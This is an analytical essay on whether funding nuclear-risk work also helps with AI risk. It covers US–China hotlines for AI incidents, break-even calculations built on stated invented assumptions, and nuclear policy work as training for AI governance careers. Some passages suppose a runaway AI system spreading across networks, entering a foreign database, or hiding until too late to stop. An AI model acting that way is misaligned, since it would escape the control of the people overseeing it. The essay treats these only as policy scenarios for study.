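Governments may be more willing to talk about some AI incidents than China was to talk about the balloon, because both countries gain from a call if a runaway system threatens them both. But a government whose own laboratory has lost control of a system is in roughly China's position, with something embarrassing to explain. It may prefer to stay silent and hope to fix the problem first.

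The other side also has to believe the message. In a scenario exercise at the Geneva workshop, participants played four fictional nuclear powers whose communications were failing. They became less and less able to tell deliberate deception from technical failure. An AI incident would raise the same doubt, because an attacker would also say "our AI did this, and nobody ordered it." AI has also made it easier to fake a caller's identity. A Russian prankster once convinced Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland, that he was talking to the head of the United Nations.

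*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) recommends that Washington and Beijing start talking regularly before a crisis. This fits Helvey's explanation, since officials learn through frequent routine contact who is on the other end and what they are allowed to say.

### Whether a nuclear line would serve an AI incident

Nuclear and military hotlines carry short political messages between leaders or commanders, usually that something isn't an attack. To contain a runaway AI system, governments would also have to exchange technical details about what the system is, which networks it has reached and how to shut it down. Most of the people who know these details work for AI companies and cybersecurity agencies.

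| Incident | What the other government needs to know | Suitable line |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous weapon strays from its swarm | Nobody intended it | Existing military line |
| An AI system interferes with a nuclear command network | No government ordered it, and which systems it has affected | Leaders' or military line, backed by technical staff |
| A civilian AI system spreads across both countries' networks | How to recognise it and cut it off | Separate AI channel |
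| A model enters a foreign database during a test | What it saw or changed | Separate AI channel, or none |

The two dangers are closest in the incident in the second row. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese security experts warned just before the September summit that such an incident could leave either government only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists their proposals, which include putting nuclear systems off limits, keeping humans in control of consequential cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

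A nuclear hotline would help prevent a misread AI incident from starting a nuclear war, even if nobody had designed it with AI in mind. A donor can count that benefit under nuclear risk or AI risk, but not both.

Ruhl thought either a dedicated line or an agreement to discuss AI on existing lines could work. Godek and Elmgren recommend a new body for AI incidents in general and adapted defence channels for military AI "in the physical world". The governments seem to have chosen something similar, with an AI channel and a separate memorandum on military communications. Keeping them separate seems right, since the lines need different people and information. It also means a grant for the nuclear line doesn't necessarily do much for the AI one.

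### The break-even share for hotlines

A rough calculation shows how much the design matters. It keeps the earlier assumptions about the size of the two risks, the best AI safety project and the effect of a nuclear war on AI development. It adds these, which are also invented:

- 12% of nuclear risk would vanish if Washington and Beijing had a perfect line for nuclear crises.
- 5% of AI risk would vanish if they had a perfect line for AI incidents.
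- A $1 million project to improve the nuclear line delivers 0.1% of the benefit of a perfect one. It can handle a fifth of the AI incidents that matter.
- Spending a tenth of the budget on AI thresholds and technical staff makes the line suitable for all of those incidents, but leaves 10% less for everything else.

| Version of the project | Reduction in nuclear risk, in millionths | Reduction in AI risk, in millionths | Break-even share | Share achieved |
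|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear line only | 6.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 16% |
| Line redesigned for AI incidents too | 5.4 | 5.0 | 46% | 50% |
| Redesigned line, but half the calls go unanswered | 2.7 | 2.5 | 73% | 25% |

The nuclear line on its own falls well short of the AI safety project. The redesigned line leads the project by four percentage points, but the likely error in these figures is far larger, so the two are effectively tied. An advocate who believes in the AI co-benefit should want the redesign, because it gives up a little nuclear benefit for a large gain on AI.

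Unanswered calls halve the co-benefit and raise the share that the project needs, because both benefits depend on the same person picking up the phone. By contrast, the AI safety project is no less valuable when Beijing doesn't answer.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that a perfect line would remove 5% of AI risk. If the true figure is 1%, the redesigned line's share is only about 14%. A runaway AI might act too fast for any call to help, or hide until it was too late to stop. An alert could also do harm if it revealed how a company's most advanced system works. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details, and warns that distrust could slow even those.

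The evidence suggests that a nuclear hotline would also help somewhat with AI incidents, mainly those that look like an attack. A hotline that both governments design for AI incidents could serve both goals well, and might even be near-optimal for AI, but only on assumptions that nobody has tested. The easiest assumption to test is that someone will answer. The two governments could hold unannounced drills on the new line and record how long it takes to reach an official with authority to speak, and a donor could make further funding depend on the results.

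## Nuclear policy work as preparation for AI governance

A nuclear project that does little for AI safety might still train people who later make AI safer. Someone who spends two years on arms control learns how governments bargain over dangerous technology, meets officials and earns a reputation. This could help in AI governance, the work of designing laws, standards and agreements for AI. This claim is harder to check than claims about hotlines or launch rules, because any benefit comes years later and depends on what people do with their careers.

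### Aird's indirect goals

In *8 possible high-level goals for work on nuclear risk*, Michael Aird lists five indirect benefits that effective altruists might hope to get from nuclear work:

- Career capital: a person gains knowledge, skills, credibility and contacts that help them work on another topic later, usually AI.
- Movement strengthening: people working on AI can borrow a nuclear specialist's contacts and credibility, for instance by asking for an introduction to a national security adviser.
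- Translatable knowledge: research on nuclear weapons produces lessons that apply directly to AI or to biological risks.
- Movement growth: people who care about nuclear war join a movement that visibly takes it seriously, and some of them move on to other causes.
- Epistemic hygiene: correcting effective altruists' mistakes about nuclear weapons shows them how they may be going wrong elsewhere.

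Aird tentatively ranked the first two just below reducing the long-term harm from nuclear war itself, and the last one at the bottom. He drafted the list in about three hours and called his ranking unstable. But two people told him that their organisations already saw these benefits as a major argument for doing nuclear work.

He cited Lewis's essay and worried that people already interested in nuclear risk might overestimate the indirect benefits and might not consider other ways of getting them. Work on cybersecurity, near-term AI issues, emerging technology policy or international relations more broadly could also prepare people for AI governance. So could work on climate change, perhaps, which also requires countries to solve hard coordination problems.

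He rightly gave the second worry more weight. Even an accurate estimate of what nuclear work teaches can't show that it is good preparation for AI governance if nobody has made the same estimate for cybersecurity.

Aird also thought the indirect effects could be harmful. Effective altruists who call for massive cuts to nuclear arsenals may lose credibility with national security officials, the contacts that nuclear work is supposed to provide. And a programme that recruits people through nuclear risk in the hope of moving them to AI could look like a bait-and-switch, or be one.

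### Aldred's argument

The fullest case for nuclear work as career preparation comes from Aldred (2022), in *Nuclear Risk Overview*. He was recruiting for the nuclear stream of a summer fellowship at the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI), which trained junior researchers. His argument has four steps:

1. AI governance is hugely important, and in a few years it will need more good researchers.
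2. Junior researchers are struggling to get in. Aldred quotes 80,000 Hours, which wrote in 2021 that it had been very hard to enter the field as a researcher without quickly becoming one of its top 30 or so people.
3. They can do useful research on nuclear risk straight away. By Aldred and Aird's count, only the equivalent of about 12 full-time people in the existential risk community worked on it, so there were still easy opportunities.
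4. While doing that research, they build skills for AI governance.

Aldred recognised that the argument depends mostly on the fourth step. He wrote that he knew about motivated reasoning and suspicious convergence, had thought critically about whether they explained his view, and had concluded that he truly believed it.

To guard against cherry-picking, Aldred also started from a general list of goals that Aird had already written for projects that train researchers. He picked the goals most relevant to a summer fellow, and only then wrote down how nuclear research would help with each.

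| Goal | For nuclear research | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Research skills | People learn to research existential risks by researching one | None given |
| Knowledge | It teaches geopolitics and how policy and coordination work | It isn't the knowledge that AI governance needs most |
| Contacts | Fellows meet researchers and perhaps policymakers | It isn't the network that AI governance needs most |
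| Testing fit | Fellows find out whether research suits them, perhaps better than on AI questions, which have less direct uses | None given |
| Evidence for employers | Good past research is the most credible sign of ability | None given |

Aldred offered nuclear fellows a place on a seminar programme about AI governance to fill the two gaps he had found. Unlike many advocates, he was therefore willing to change the project to serve its second goal.

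His self-check is weaker evidence, because he would probably have reported the same belief even if he had been biased. Fixing the goals in advance was more useful because it kept him from choosing only the goals that suited nuclear work, though it didn't prevent him from choosing a weak rival to compare it with.

Aldred and Aird are not independent sources either, because the idea came out of a conversation between them. Both also draw on an unnamed insider, apparently the same person, since each reports the remark that it is "relatively easy to get to the forefront of the field". This insider might advise people interested in AI and international security to start with the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons, because policymakers found that more credible than work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

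### The choice of an unrelated internship

Aldred compares nuclear research with what he thinks an aspiring AI governance researcher would do after failing to get a place on an AI project. He considers either a summer internship unrelated to existential risk, combined with reading about AI in the evenings, or independent research on a grant, without a mentor. After asking a few people, he is 80% confident that the internship is at least 20 times as common, so he uses only the internship in his comparison.

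Nuclear research is clearly better preparation for AI governance than an unrelated internship. Aldred's points about research skills, testing fit and evidence for employers are all reasons to think that researching an existential risk is better practice than not researching one, which is probably true. But a project on pandemics or extreme climate change, which CERI also offered, would have the same advantages. Only the point about geopolitics and policy is at all specific to nuclear weapons, and someone could learn about both in other parts of international relations.

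The choice is especially odd because Aldred wrote this part of his post for people undecided between the nuclear stream and another CERI stream, not an internship elsewhere.

Suppose a summer in an unrelated internship adds 10 points of value to a future career in AI governance, a summer of nuclear research adds 30, and a summer working on near-term AI policy adds 40. Nuclear research is then three times as valuable as the internship but three-quarters as valuable as the AI policy job. Only the second comparison helps someone who could get the AI policy job.

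In this example, nuclear research could still be the better choice, but its direct benefits would have to exceed those of the AI policy job by 10 points. One of Aird's reviewers suggested that people should train on a problem that is itself a plausible existential risk, and Aird thought the extra direct value might be what makes some training worthwhile. Aldred's third step, that a newcomer can do something useful about nuclear risk in one summer, may therefore matter more than he thought.

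Aldred acknowledged in a note that nuclear risk might not be the best training ground, and credited Aird with the list of other options. He also excluded anyone who could already get a job in AI governance. Aird replied to the post, agreeing that nuclear work would be the best next step for some people, but said that many other paths were more direct and that some were very open to beginners. He suggested that many people should apply to both, because applying is often quick and people are bad at judging their own chances.

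### Routes into AI governance in 2026

Aldred's second step is less convincing now than when it was written. *Various - Fellowships List* covers more than 60 fellowships in AI safety, governance and neighbouring fields. At GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, a record 74 people took part in three-month fellowships in 2025, more than twice the roughly 30 people 80,000 Hours had in mind in 2021. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a law student, a computer scientist and someone who had worked at the Foreign Office, none of whom needed to go through a nuclear programme first.

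Competition is still fierce. In *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026) put acceptance rates at programmes like theirs between 1% and 5%, and their own at about 3%. Nuclear programmes look easier to enter. A two-week nuclear policy course at the University of California accepted 32 of nearly 150 applicants, or about 21%, according to IGCC (2026), which runs it.

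The gap is smaller than it looks, because people can apply to many AI fellowships. If ten programmes each picked 3% of their applicants at random, someone who applied to all ten would have a 26% chance of getting at least one place. But programmes tend to want the same people, so the odds are better for strong applicants and worse for weak ones. Many applicants will still need a fallback. Aldred's comparison with an internship is fairer for them than for people choosing between fellowships, but they could also work in cybersecurity or near-term AI policy.

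A summer of nuclear research also prepares people for only some of the available jobs. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* says the roles most in demand include operations, communications, management and policy engagement. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* says the main prerequisite for technical work on AI governance is a quantitative background. It also notes that some government roles require a security clearance. A nuclear job in government might provide one, but so might a job in cybersecurity or intelligence.

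Money has moved towards AI as well. *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) summarises conversations with more than 25 people, mostly senior managers and researchers. It gives the author's impression that over 60% of effective altruists' resources for catastrophic risks went to AI or problems that follow from it, while nuclear security received almost nothing from the movement and perhaps $30 million from all philanthropy.

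CERI made the same shift. It became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), and in 2024 it limited its fellowship to AI. Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* records a grant of £661,720 for a version that covered existential risks in general. Longterm Wiki's *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge AI Fellowship* records £611,738 from the same funder for a version that covered only AI and no longer had a nuclear stream. When ERA announced the change, a former manager of its climate research commented that junior people now found jobs and internships much more easily in AI than in some other areas of existential risk.

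The shortage of nuclear funding makes it harder to build a career in nuclear work, but it may also make each nuclear researcher more useful in preventing nuclear war. That is a reason to do the work to prevent nuclear war, rather than to prepare for AI governance.

The first step of Aldred's argument also needs updating. According to *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, so many junior people had become interested in AI safety by early 2024 that the main shortage might again be of mentors and managers. Training more beginners through nuclear research wouldn't quickly fix that shortage. An arms-control official with 15 years of experience could help sooner, so the argument may now work better for senior people than for the students Aldred had in mind.

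### Programmes that combine the two fields

One new programme teaches experienced nuclear specialists about AI, but it isn't meant to change their careers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026) describes a Carnegie-funded programme of five days' technical training near San Francisco, monthly online seminars and group projects. Applicants typically need at least seven to ten years' experience, and participants stay in their jobs during the programme.

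The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 participants, chosen from over 100 applicants. They include officers who brief generals on nuclear options and an official from the State Department centre that manages secure lines to other governments. Knowing more about AI should help them with early warning and crisis communication, but this mostly reduces nuclear risk and has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

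The accelerator is also mild evidence against one of Aldred's points. The institute's director of nuclear policy calls nuclear and AI policy "often siloed worlds". If people with a decade in nuclear policy need a special programme to meet AI researchers, a student is unlikely to make many AI contacts during a summer of nuclear research.

NukeLab's *Emerging Technology Fellows*, a student programme at William & Mary in the United States, has a similar emphasis. Its students studied quantum computing in 2022, anti-satellite weapons in 2023, and AI and nuclear weapons in 2024. They learn to assess how a new technology affects relations between nuclear states, which is useful but covers a small part of AI governance.

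### People who changed fields

There seems to be no good data on moves from nuclear to AI policy. The closest evidence is the same former climate manager's remark that 75% of the 2022 fellows from one of CERI's non-AI streams had since found jobs or been offered PhD places on projects related to existential risk from AI. The manager didn't name the stream, but considered this about as good as the AI stream's record.

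It may have been the nuclear one. Aldred (2022), in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)*, lists four nuclear fellows, six on biological risks, two on climate change and three on miscellaneous topics. Four is the only one of these group sizes for which 75% is a whole number of people. If it was the nuclear group, the evidence for Aldred's fourth step is that three out of four people moved into AI. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

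At least one of the four, Sarah Weiler, did not move to AI at first. By late 2023, according to ERA, she was working on early warning of conflicts at the European Commission's research centre. Peter Rautenbach is a borderline case, because whether he counts as having moved into AI depends on how one defines AI risk. His 2022 project was about machine learning in nuclear command, and he now studies how AI advice affects people's decisions in nuclear crises, according to the European Leadership Network's *Peter Rautenbach*.

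ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows who work on risks from advanced AI. Among them are two of the six biorisk fellows from the 2022 symposium, two of the three with miscellaneous topics (space governance and representing future generations in politics) and none of the nuclear fellows. ERA chose whom to feature, so the absence of nuclear fellows proves little, but the four others show that people could also reach AI work after training in quite different fields.

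A few careers show that people can move from nuclear work to AI governance. Aird left nuclear risk research, and in 2023 he led a session on AI governance for ERA's fellows. Christina Krawec, one of ERA's managers for AI governance research, had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Department of Defense, though also at Google. Matthew Gentzel moved the other way. According to his profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety training programme, he did policy research for OpenAI and for a US government commission on AI, and now makes nuclear grants at Longview.

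### Lessons from nuclear history

Historical research has the best chance of producing a real co-benefit, because someone drafting an AI agreement can read a study of an old treaty and use it the same week, without anyone having to change careers.

Aird's examples include research on nuclear arms races, nuclear treaties and the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed that plan in 1946 to put atomic energy under an international authority, with inspections and with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which then had no bombs, wanted the American ones destroyed first, and the talks failed. Countries negotiating over advanced AI could face a similar dispute about whether the leader must give up its lead before anyone has shown that the inspections work.

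Ruhl's proposal for an AI hotline is an encouraging precedent, but it depended on his working out what the record of nuclear hotlines implied for AI. A history of the Cuban missile crisis would not have included that analysis.

Aird gives the same advice. If the main purpose of some nuclear research is to help with AI, researchers should plan and write it with that purpose in mind, and funders might treat it as an AI grant. A Cold War historian might study the Baruch Plan to learn what Stalin wanted, while a researcher thinking about AI would ask which of the plan's problems AI shares. For example, inspectors can measure a stock of uranium, but they would find it much harder to count the copies of an AI model. Both studies could use the same archives, but only the AI researcher's study deserves much credit for helping with AI.

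A funder paying for the work from an AI budget would also have to compare it with work on other kinds of history. One of CERI's 2022 fellows studied how industries had developed good practice for safety-critical technologies and what that implied for governing AI, and CERI put the project in its AI stream. A later ERA fellow studied protests against genetically modified crops to see whether protesters could slow AI down. Nuclear history may be more informative than either, since it involves rival states and weapons that could destroy them, but a funder should have to show that it is.

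One of Aird's reviewers doubted that even this research would add much. The reviewer argued that many things are about as relevant to AI as nuclear weapons are, and that people have already written a huge amount about them, so a few more reports would probably make little difference. The reviewer saw more value in a few people learning the nuclear field thoroughly, because hardly any nuclear experts both know enough about AI to draw the connections and are willing to discuss them with effective altruists. If that is right, a funder might do better to pay an arms-control historian to spend a year with an AI governance team than to commission another report.

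### A study of career outcomes

The claim about careers is easier to test than most claims about catastrophic risk, because researchers can track where people later work. Aldred and Aird included an investigation of training grounds for AI governance in their list of research ideas.

The best test would be a fellowship that randomly assigned people like Aldred's intended readers, who are willing to join any of several streams, to nuclear policy, cybersecurity, near-term AI policy or wider international relations. Researchers would follow everyone for five years, count how many then worked in AI governance, and ask specialists who didn't know each person's training to rate their work. They would need to decide beforehand whether a job on AI in nuclear command counts as AI governance, and to include people who left the field or stayed in nuclear policy.

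Such a study would need far more people than CERI's four nuclear fellows. Suppose 30% of nuclear trainees and 60% of cybersecurity trainees end up in AI governance. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 40 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 30% and 40%, they would need about 350 in each group, which would take many programmes several years.

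A cheaper version could start now. AI fellowships reject most applicants, many of them narrowly. ERA, GovAI and Pivotal could ask applicants they narrowly rejected in 2023 and 2024 what they did next and where they work today. Those who went into nuclear policy will differ in other ways from those who chose cybersecurity or an unrelated internship, so the comparison would be imperfect. But they all wanted to work on AI and had similar applications, which makes them a better sample than a list of successful alumni.
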